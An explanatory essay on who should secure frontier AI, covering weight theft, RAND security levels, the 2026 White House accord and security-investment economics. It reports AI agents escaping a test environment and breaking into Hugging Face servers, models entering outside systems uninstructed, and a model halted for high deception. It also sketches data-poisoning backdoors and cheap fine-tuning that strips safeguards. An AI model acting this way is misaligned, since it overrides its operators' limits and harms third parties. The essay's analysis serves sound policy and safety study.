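# The public sector's role in frontier AI security, and why private firms alone may not serve the public interest

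## Frontier AI security and who provides it now

Frontier AI security is the work of protecting the most capable AI models from theft, sabotage and misuse, and protecting other people's computers from the models. A few companies, most of them American, build these models and decide how well to guard them. Governments test some models and publish advice, but the advice from US federal agencies is largely voluntary. Researchers, officials and the companies disagree about whether this arrangement protects people outside the companies well enough.

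### Model weights, and why theft is permanent

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. The frontier moves as better models appear, so a model can fall behind it without changing.

A frontier model is stored as terabytes of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output, and this accounts for most of the expense. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now far behind the frontier. Running a finished model cost far less, under half a cent for about 750 words on the 2024 estimate. Someone who copies the weights therefore gets the product of the training without paying for it. The thief still needs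 computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, but may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

Developers cannot recall a model's weights once others have copied them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains this for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep, run and share them, and the developer cannot force a fix onto those copies. The same is true of stolen weights, but a thief also lacks the reputation, legal exposure and customers that give a legitimate company reasons to be careful. The experts knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a model among the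 best of its time leaked irretrievably, and pointed to language models from Meta and Mistral.

A copy also comes without reliable safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon, but the effect of this training is stored in the weights, so anyone who holds them can remove it by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to remove safeguards. Developers can make this harder by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that can work ten times better against hostile fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, though the model may lose some useful abilities.

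Users can also weaken the safeguards of closed models. In 2024 Qi and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to its customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes from this that restricting open weights misses the more basic weakness. But a company that hosts its own model can monitor how customers use the service, and can change it or close it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which reviews the same experiments, reports that removing safeguards is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the attacker has the weights. This matters for theft because a thief would have them.

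### Four security problems

Theft is the most studied security problem. The usual target is the model's weights, though a rival might also want the research methods used to produce them.

Sabotage means secretly altering a model or its training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes attacks that make a model perform worse from attacks that make it work for the attacker, such as a backdoor that makes a coding model write insecure software whenever it encounters a certain phrase. Ordinary tests tend to reveal poor performance, but they may never include the phrase that triggers a backdoor. Saboteurs don't need to break into a developer's systems, because developers collect much of their training data from the public internet. In 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" planted text in public code repositories, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its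 R1 model on it, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the larger models in that range were no better protected. Frontier models are much larger still, so applying this result to them requires some extrapolation.

Customers can also misuse a model without a break-in, by using an ordinary account to persuade it to help with a crime. Companies respond with refusal training, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. These safeguards have improved, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that attackers still got past them at a high rate.

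The remaining problem is that a model can enter outside computer systems on its own, without a human attacker, as happened during several companies' tests in 2026. It concerns agents, which are models with software tools that let them act as well as answer. The official definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the electronic intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" excludes cases in which an outsider has slipped the agent hidden orders. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system. The agent can also cause harm without hacking, for example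 by making an unauthorised payment.

Developers therefore have to defend against their own agents. NIST, NSA and CISA advise them to give agents access only to approved network addresses, to build ways of stopping agents quickly, and to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their environment. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering the same division for its general handbook on incidents, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

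The four problems are connected. Stolen weights make misuse easier, and an agent that copied its own weights to an outside computer would be stealing them.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* provides a common yardstick for protection against theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one. From this it derives five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system's level depends on which attackers it can probably stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

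| Level | Attacker | One of the defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur, or an attack sprayed at random targets | Staff need more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | A professional hacker who makes a moderate effort | The weights stay on servers and never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate, or a disgruntled employee | Even authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
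| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state hacking group | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | Outside production use, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, and everyone works under supervision |

The step from SL2 to SL3 is larger than one might expect from the numbering, because SL2 does not account for insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks at that level. Higher levels increasingly make work slower and less convenient, as well as requiring more money. SL5 calls for eight independent layers of security. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible at the time, and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

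The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop everybody to the view that nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND presented the lists of measures as information for security teams and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

Companies can therefore refer to the scale loosely. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as "aligned with RAND SL2", as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) noted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy in which such alignment covers RAND's goals and principles but not the concrete measures. Outsiders who read "SL2" in a company document learn much more about the company's security goals than about the protections it has installed.

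Since 2024 others have extended the scale. The most detailed addition is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. It describes the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. To stop such an attacker, the draft proposes a network cut off from the outside. The model weights sit in smaller enclaves within that network, and the enclaves' outgoing connections are physically too narrow to let the weights out, even if the other defences fail. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft covers sabotage as well as theft, and leaves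 open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 study, has since proposed a national effort to reach the same level.

Like model weights, the techniques and know-how that make models better are worth stealing. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) built a parallel five-level scale for this knowledge. They found 44 ways it could leak, some as simple as a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Encrypting files does not prevent such leaks, so their central measure is to limit how much any one person knows. For sabotage, Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable framework with defined levels and concrete guidance.

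### Who does the work today

Company security teams provide most frontier AI security. They decide who can access the model weights, watch for intruders and set the filters on customers' requests. Some developers have publicly committed to withstanding criminal syndicates and insiders, roughly SL3, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that others have made no public commitment on security.

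The teams depend on other businesses. Cloud providers own many of the data centres where models run, and supply the guards, the locks and much of the basic security software. The teams also depend on chip makers, since some protections have to be built into the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the security designs of commercial AI chips do not cover physical attacks on the chip, and that changing such designs takes years. Contractors can give attackers another way in. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

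The main US government body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows the administration's preferred term for AI, which an executive order now requires in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has no permanent head and is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. The UK institute tests models and studies how well their safeguards hold.

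Intelligence agencies know more about foreign hackers than any company does, and the NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center. It worked with CAISI and CISA to write the October 2026 guidance on control incidents, which lists ten voluntary practices. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

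Irregular, an outside testing company, attacks AI systems with their owners' permission to find weaknesses, and sells assessments and audits to both developers and governments. In a third-party audit, the subject of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), an outside body goes beyond testing a model and examines the AI company's own practices, with access to information that the public does not have. Testers also have commercial interests. Three people who work for Irregular co-wrote *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which discloses that its recommendations, including more auditing, could expand the company's market.

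### The terms of the dispute

Arguments about who should do this work use ideas from economics and regulation. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. If thieves use a stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer harm that the AI company's security budget did not account for. A public good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that is hard to withhold from those who have not paid. AI Frontiers gives the example of fixing bugs in free software that the whole industry uses. Every company benefits from the fix, so each would prefer that a competitor pay for it.

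Self-regulation means that companies set, check and enforce their own rules. A compliance regime puts a body in charge of security requirements, checks whether companies meet them, and imposes consequences if they do not. That body may be a government agency or an industry association that certifies its members. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven such regimes in US industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that security gaps were more common where one of these parts was weak. The October 2026 practices set out expectations without inspections or penalties, so they are not a compliance regime.

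The public interest is the interest of everyone affected, including people who never use AI and people in other countries. An administration may want to win an election, help domestic industry or gain a military advantage, and these aims only sometimes match the public interest. AP reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also told AP that staff at the centre had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings would be softened to suit the technology industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Whoever is right, people exposed to a dangerous model have an interest in hearing about it, even when the news embarrasses the administration. An argument for government involvement therefore has to show both that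 companies neglect the public interest and that the government would serve it better.

There are four positions on who should secure frontier AI. Some people would leave security to the companies, which know their systems best and have valuable property to protect. Others want governments to contribute standards, intelligence and testing, and some of them also want binding rules. A third group wants independent firms to audit developers under rules that a public authority sets. A fourth wants the government to control the development of frontier models.

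## The case for leaving security to the companies

Supporters of leaving frontier AI security to the companies argue that developers already have strong reasons to protect their models and can respond to new threats faster than a legislature can. Under this approach, courts would still enforce existing laws, but the government would not set security requirements for AI developers.

The Trump administration holds a version of this view, as does David Sacks, who was the president's AI adviser until early 2026 and chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also welcomes self-regulation but would accept a federal law on certain terms.

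### Why a developer would protect its models

A developer's model weights are its main asset. The developer earns back the cost of training by selling access to a model that its competitors lack. A thief could use the weights to sell a competing service, or study the model to improve a rival one. On this view, nobody loses more from a theft than the developer, so it does not need a government order to guard the weights.

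Business customers add to the pressure. Many ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses the supplier's security controls, or for certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A developer that cannot provide them may lose contracts. However, these are general assessments for companies that handle other people's data, so a bank learns more from them about the safety of its own records than about whether a foreign intelligence agency could copy the model's weights.

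Investors also have a lot to lose. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, many on Wall Street expected the company to be worth more than $2 trillion. A serious security failure could destroy much of that value.

Sacks made the argument in a post on X on 13 September 2026, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development of new models until safeguards caught up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. Sacks replied that their companies set the pace and could slow down without anyone's permission. They also had selfish reasons to be careful. Product liability law can make a company pay for harm caused by its defective products, so a model that enabled a destructive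 cyberattack might cost its developer a great deal. Customers also dislike models that behave unpredictably.

Sacks pointed to an incident in July 2026, when agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, where they ran code on dozens of servers, as Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) recounts. Sacks argued that after the incident, trading some of a model's power for reliability was simply good business. OpenAI made such a trade in late September, when it stopped work on GPT-6.1 Astra because the model showed high levels of deception.

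The liability part of the argument is harder to assess, because AI developers have faced few such lawsuits. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Social media companies have a longer record of being sued. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, told the Broadband Breakfast panel that the United States went three decades without a legal framework for social media and relied on lawsuits instead, most recently one that Meta settled with state attorneys general for $17 billion. A settlement that large would worry any company, so Sacks is right that lawsuits can hurt. But a settlement that may come many years later has less influence on a company deciding whether to delay a model this month.

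### Expertise and speed

The companies employ the engineers who know the models best. They can change a filter or close an abusive account within days, while a legislature may need years to pass a law and more years to amend it. In the meantime, the law may require a defence that attackers have learned to get around.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that thorough research on AI risks could take decades to mature, and that rules written before then could be badly designed and obstruct progress. Karnofsky therefore suggested that companies move quickly by treating their safety policies like early versions of a product, which they release, test in practice and keep revising. This supports giving companies room to experiment but not leaving them alone, since Karnofsky also wanted policymakers to encourage frequent revision and critics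 to check whether it happened.

Lawmakers can also write rules that go out of date more slowly. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) is a set of pledges that the Biden administration obtained from leading developers. Where the pledges mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful than the company's current best. A binding rule could use the same kind of threshold, which rises as models improve.

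Government may also lack the means to check the companies' work. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told the same panel that only people with access to large amounts of computing power can do the research needed to hold developers accountable. He raised this as a worry about accountability, but supporters of self-regulation can cite it as a reason to rely on the companies' own experts. However, if outsiders cannot check a developer's work, they have little basis for trusting its assurances.

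The administration's main concern is competition with China. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*, a legal analysis of the administration's 2025 strategy, concluded that the administration would use the tools it had to keep government from slowing AI innovation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the vice president repeated the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Sanger describes the administration as arguing that regulation would invite China to overtake the United States. This argument is stronger against rules that slow development than against rules that prevent theft, because a lead over China is worth much less if Chinese hackers can copy the weights.

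Sacks also suspects the companies' motives. He wrote that if they demand their preferred regulations in exchange for slowing down, the public will know they were attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Small competitors might struggle with compliance costs that large companies can easily afford. Cato is concerned about a patchwork of state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, as long as it overrides the state laws.

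### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration put self-regulation into practice on 29 September 2026 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed the one-page document with executives from six companies: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The missing signatures matter for security because other developers depend on both companies' data centres.

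The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". Each company should:

1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems;
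2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to see that the company fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls from outside;
4. have an independent committee of its board of directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal and external checkers.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

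The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to be "policing each other". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin compared it with the agreements his former US Treasury team negotiated with companies over foreign investments. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Martin noted that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, words that a government lawyer would strike from such an agreement because nobody could prove a breach. In a firmer line, the signatories say their companies are committed to the controls and audits whether or not anyone requires them.

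The 2023 Biden-era pledges were also voluntary, but the companies intended them to last only until regulations on the same issues came into force. The 2026 signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn their steps into law over time.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when administration officials met the six companies and the White House announced the dates below. These dates come from a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026) and from TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report on the same statement.

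| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They also stressed the need to develop standards for auditing the controls. The auditors are due to start work a month before the minimum standards are due, and perhaps well before anyone has agreed how to audit against them.

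The accord's effect depends on how much the signatories were already doing. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article critical of the accord, claims that every signatory already had all four layers. Sanger reports more cautiously that many of the executives were already taking the steps. The December promise to form teams and hire auditors suggests that at least some companies had gaps to fill.

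### What the accord leaves open

The accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard points out. Two companies could both pass an audit after very different examinations. The accord also sets no penalty for companies that ignore it and does not require them to publish audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Customers and investors cannot punish a company for a failed audit they never hear about, so the lack of a publication requirement weakens the market pressure on which the case for leaving security to the companies depends.

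Critics also objected that the companies can decide what the promises mean. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, wrote that the accord lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert quoted in Nautilus, noted that the document doesn't define "robust internal controls" or provide a way to measure them.

The four layers also leave out one of the main security problems, the theft of model weights. They deal with dangerous capabilities and with models that enter other people's systems, but a company could carry out all four and still have weights that a criminal group could steal. Supporters might answer that a promise to prevent theft is the least necessary, because preventing it is where a developer's own interest is strongest.

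Cato's assessment is the most useful one from the accord's supporters. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) praises the accord's flexibility and sees an advantage in letting each company choose its auditor. Londono also argues that the accord is easier to enforce than critics think, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can punish companies that break their public promises. But Londono asks when and how the government may intervene, what tools it may use, and whether voluntary rules will last.

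The FTC is a real check on AI companies. By the time Londono wrote, it had disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others over their disclosures and their containment of agents, according to AI Central. It has the most power over broken promises when the promises are precise. A company that promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December and didn't would clearly have broken its word, while one that promised "robust" controls could argue for years about whether its weak controls qualified. The dates announced in December therefore help, and detailed standards would help more.

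Sacks also defended the accord as far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. That is a fair reply to people who want only a treaty, but it does not explain why Congress should not act. He also argued that existing law would already punish a negligent company. Critics answered that such law takes effect only after the damage, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports. Representative Ro Khanna wants the auditors to report to a federal agency, which could then learn of a weakness before anyone exploited it.

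The accord also does not settle who can stop a release. An auditor can report a problem and the board committee can make sure the company fixes it, but the accord gives no outsider the power to delay a model. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary on the 2025 AI Action Plan raised the same problem a year earlier. The main developers had promised to hold back a dangerous model until they had enough safeguards, but there was no agreement on what was enough or who would decide.

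The government has nonetheless restricted access to models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models in June 2026. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The administration's hands-off policy thus has an exception with no published criteria, and Londono's questions about when and how the government may intervene remain unanswered.

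Sacks would leave the decision to the companies. Any company can hold back its own model, but it may lose customers to a rival that does not, which is why Amodei and Altman wanted common rules. Sacks told them to stop asking for relief from antitrust law and to agree not to build superintelligence. It is hard to see how they could safely make that agreement without the relief, because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk violating antitrust law.

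### When companies' losses match the public's

The case for leaving security to the companies depends on any failure that would badly hurt the public also hurting the company badly, even if their losses aren't equal. The company's losses must also be certain enough to affect its spending beforehand. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin describes this spending as a business decision, in which a company puts more money into safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as a dollar spent on better models. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, so it had strong reasons to spend on whatever would bring in customers.

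A developer's losses best match the harm it causes when a failure is public and easy to trace. The Hugging Face attack led to a lawsuit and a great deal of bad publicity for OpenAI. However, PYMNTS reports that some organisations never noticed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had entered their systems during tests. An organisation that does not know about a break-in cannot sue or complain, so the developer faces consequences only if somebody discloses the incident. Other businesses also have to spend money before any attack takes place. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, and the banks have to pay for those defences.

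Theft looks like the best case for leaving security to the companies, since the weights are the developer's own property, but other people could lose far more from it than the developer does. The developer still has its copy and can go on selling access to the model. If the thief is an intelligence agency that never offers a competing service, the developer may lose few customers, even if the agency uses the model to attack other people. The developer's loss also shrinks once it has a better model to sell, although the thief can keep using the stolen copy.

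## Why a company spends less on security than the public needs

A well-run developer can still protect its models less than the public would want, because it weighs the cost of security against its own losses rather than everyone's. Economists have formulas for the size of this shortfall, which also show that in some cases it is too small to justify government action.

### How much security is worth buying

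Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. Suppose somebody will certainly try to steal it. Let v be the thief's chance of success if the company adds nothing to its existing security, and let L be the company's loss from a theft. In the simplest version of the formula, spending z dollars lowers the thief's chance of success to

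S = v / (az + 1)

where a measures how much protection each dollar buys. The first dollars help most, and the risk never quite reaches zero.

The company wants the smallest possible total of expected loss and spending, S·L + z. It should keep spending as long as one more dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. That reduction is avL/(az + 1)², which shrinks as z grows. Setting it equal to 1 gives the best amount to spend:

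z = (√(avL) − 1) / a

If avL is 1 or less, the company spends nothing extra, because even the first dollar would save it no more than a dollar. Otherwise it spends at most a quarter of vL, the loss it would expect without extra security. Gordon and Loeb found a ceiling of about 37% for two broader families of formulas. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), mathematicians later extended this ceiling to many other formulas, and other researchers found exceptions. Someone who cared equally about everybody would also accept some risk of theft, so a company that does so is not necessarily neglecting the public.

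### Adding other people's losses

In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and co-authors extended the formula to include externalities. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that they added the losses of other organisations and individuals to the company's own. The calculation stays the same, but L is now the loss to society as a whole.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an AI developer. Without extra spending, a thief has a 20% chance of stealing the model weights (v = 0.2). Extra spending has a productivity of a = 10⁻⁸ per dollar, so the first $100 million halves the risk.

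| Loss that the spender takes into account | Best spending | Remaining risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $216 million | 6.3% |
| $100 billion | $1.31 billion | 1.4% |
| $120 billion | $1.45 billion | 1.3% |

Suppose a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and society as a whole, including the developer, $100 billion. The developer stops spending on security at $216 million, where one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by exactly a dollar. That dollar would reduce society's expected loss by $20. Raising spending to $1.31 billion would reduce society's expected loss by $4.9 billion, but the developer has no reason to do it, because it would spend another $1.1 billion to reduce its own expected loss by only about $250 million.

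Now suppose the developer would lose $100 billion and society $120 billion. The developer spends $1.31 billion when $1.45 billion would be best, a shortfall of just under 10%. In the first case, the shortfall added $3.8 billion to society's total of security spending and expected losses. Here it adds about $13 million, and a regulator could easily cost more than that.

The largest developers could lose this much. If a company were worth $2 trillion, as many on Wall Street expected Anthropic to be, a theft that destroyed 5% of its value would cost shareholders $100 billion. Supporters of self-regulation can therefore accept the calculation and still conclude that companies will protect themselves almost as well as the public needs.

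The dispute thus depends on how large outside losses are compared with the developer's own. In this formula, the developer accepts more risk than is best for society, by a factor equal to the square root of society's loss divided by the developer's. The risk is about 4.5 times the best level if society loses 20 times as much as the developer, but only about 1.1 times the best level if society loses 1.2 times as much.

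The ratio also depends on the kind of failure, and is lower for a public disaster that investigators trace to the developer than for a quiet theft by an intelligence agency. Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the public may never learn of such a theft, so it could harm users and national security while the company suffers no direct loss. A developer could therefore spend far too little on stopping spies even if it spends nearly enough on preventing public disasters.

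Fraud at cash machines offers some evidence that security depends on who pays when it fails. Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* describes how countries handled disputed withdrawals. In the United States the bank had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and then faced epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Other differences between the countries may have contributed. The case also shows that a security budget is only a rough guide to security, so a government that forced AI developers to spend more would not necessarily make them more secure.

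Economists widely accept the general point. Anderson and Moore compare connecting insecure computers to the internet with air pollution, because the people who connect them do not bear the full consequences. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) acknowledges that externalities may lead even rational private companies to invest too little in cybersecurity.

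### Several developers and one thief

A thief who wants a frontier model needs to steal only one. Suppose five developers have equally capable models and each accepts the 6.3% risk of theft from the example. If the risks are independent, the chance that someone steals at least one model is about 28%. If each developer accepted a 1.4% risk instead, the chance would be about 7%. In practice, developers share cloud providers, contractors and software, so their risks overlap. The overlap makes it somewhat less likely that anyone steals a model, but more likely that a single weakness exposes several developers.

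The 28% figure shows how exposed the public is, but it does not prove that the developers spend too little. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* studies systems that are only as secure as their weakest part. If all the parties have the same costs and benefits, each can act in its own interest and the group can still reach the level of security that is best for it. The problem arises when they differ, because the party with the least to gain from security, relative to its cost, then sets the level for everyone. Security also tends to get worse as more parties join, because a larger group is more likely to include one that finds security very expensive. A small developer that catches up with the frontier could be this party, since it has less revenue to protect and less money for guards and engineers. Varian counts only the parties' own losses, so harm to people outside the group is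 a further reason for more security.

Neglect by one company can also make security a worse investment for the others. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) gives the example of airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that screens its own luggage can still lose a plane to a bag from another airline. This happened to Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, when a bomb checked in at Malta reached the plane through Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either transfer.

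In their numerical example, screening costs each of two airlines 185. If the other airline also screens, screening prevents an expected loss of 200, which is more than it costs. If the other doesn't, screening prevents an expected loss of only 180, because a transferred bag might destroy the plane anyway. So either both airlines screen or neither does. If neither does, each expects to lose 280 instead of paying 185. To avoid this, each airline only needs to be confident that the other will screen, and a trade association might provide that confidence.

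If screening cost 250, a trade association's assurance would not be enough. Both airlines would still be better off if both screened, but each would save money by dropping out, whatever the other did, so they would need a penalty for breaking the agreement. This matters for the White House accord because voluntary coordination can work when assurance is enough, but is likely to fail when each company saves money by dropping out.

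AI developers depend on each other in a similar way. Theft hurts a developer partly by creating a new competitor with an equally good model. If a rival guards a similar model badly, that competitor may appear anyway, so the developer gains less from guarding its own weights.

However, the threat of theft can also lead companies to spend too much on security. Kunreuther and Heal note that a burglar who sees an alarm on one house may rob the house next door. The alarm protects its owner partly by shifting the risk to neighbours, so householders might buy more alarms than the street needs. Hidden protection has the opposite effect. Kunreuther and Heal cite research by Ayres and Levitt on LoJack, a concealed device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, so it protected every car in the area, and the buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit. If spies can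 see which AI developers are well protected, strong security at one company may send them to another, which benefits the public much less than it benefits the company.

### Security takes time

The formula counts what a company spends on security, but the delay security causes may matter more. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in early 2025 that security burdened AI companies mainly by slowing them down. Fewer employees can contribute to the work if access to the model weights is restricted, and fewer can spot a mistake or suggest a better idea if teams keep their methods from each other. Researchers who find the rules too annoying can also leave for a competitor.

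Brundage judged that no leading developer of large language models was then more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company could not accept a measure that halved its speed, so companies raised their security gradually, as far as they thought competition allowed. Brundage expected that this would not be enough to stop the most capable states.

This pressure is much older than frontier AI. Anderson explained why software companies released insecure products in the 1990s. In markets where the first successful product attracts users who then attract more, it is profitable to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Security also made work harder for the outside programmers whose applications drew customers to a product, so a company that insisted on security could lose the programmers and then the customers.

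Racing can greatly reduce how much a company spends on security. Suppose that for every dollar the developer in the first example spends on security, delays cost it another three dollars in profit. The amount it is best off spending falls from $216 million to $58 million, and the risk of theft doubles to nearly 13%. Society loses less than the full three dollars, because when a customer switches to a rival, the rival gains much of what the first company loses. Racing therefore makes security more expensive for each company than for society as a whole.

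A rule that slowed all competitors equally would remove much of this disadvantage. But it would not help against foreign competitors the rule didn't cover, and it would delay useful products, which is a loss to the public. The argument is therefore strongest for measures that would make a company fall behind if it adopted them alone, but would delay products only slightly.

A developer with a short lead over its rivals also has less to lose from theft. If rivals will match its model within months, the developer loses only a few months of advantage when the model is stolen.

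### Damages larger than a company can pay

A court could in principle close the gap by making developers pay for the harm they cause. If the developer in the first example were liable for all $95 billion of outside losses, it would choose to spend the full $1.31 billion on security. This remedy fails if the company does not have the money to cover those losses.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a possible bill for $100,000 the same as a bill for $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they own. They therefore take too little care. They may also take on activities that are too dangerous to be worthwhile. For example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

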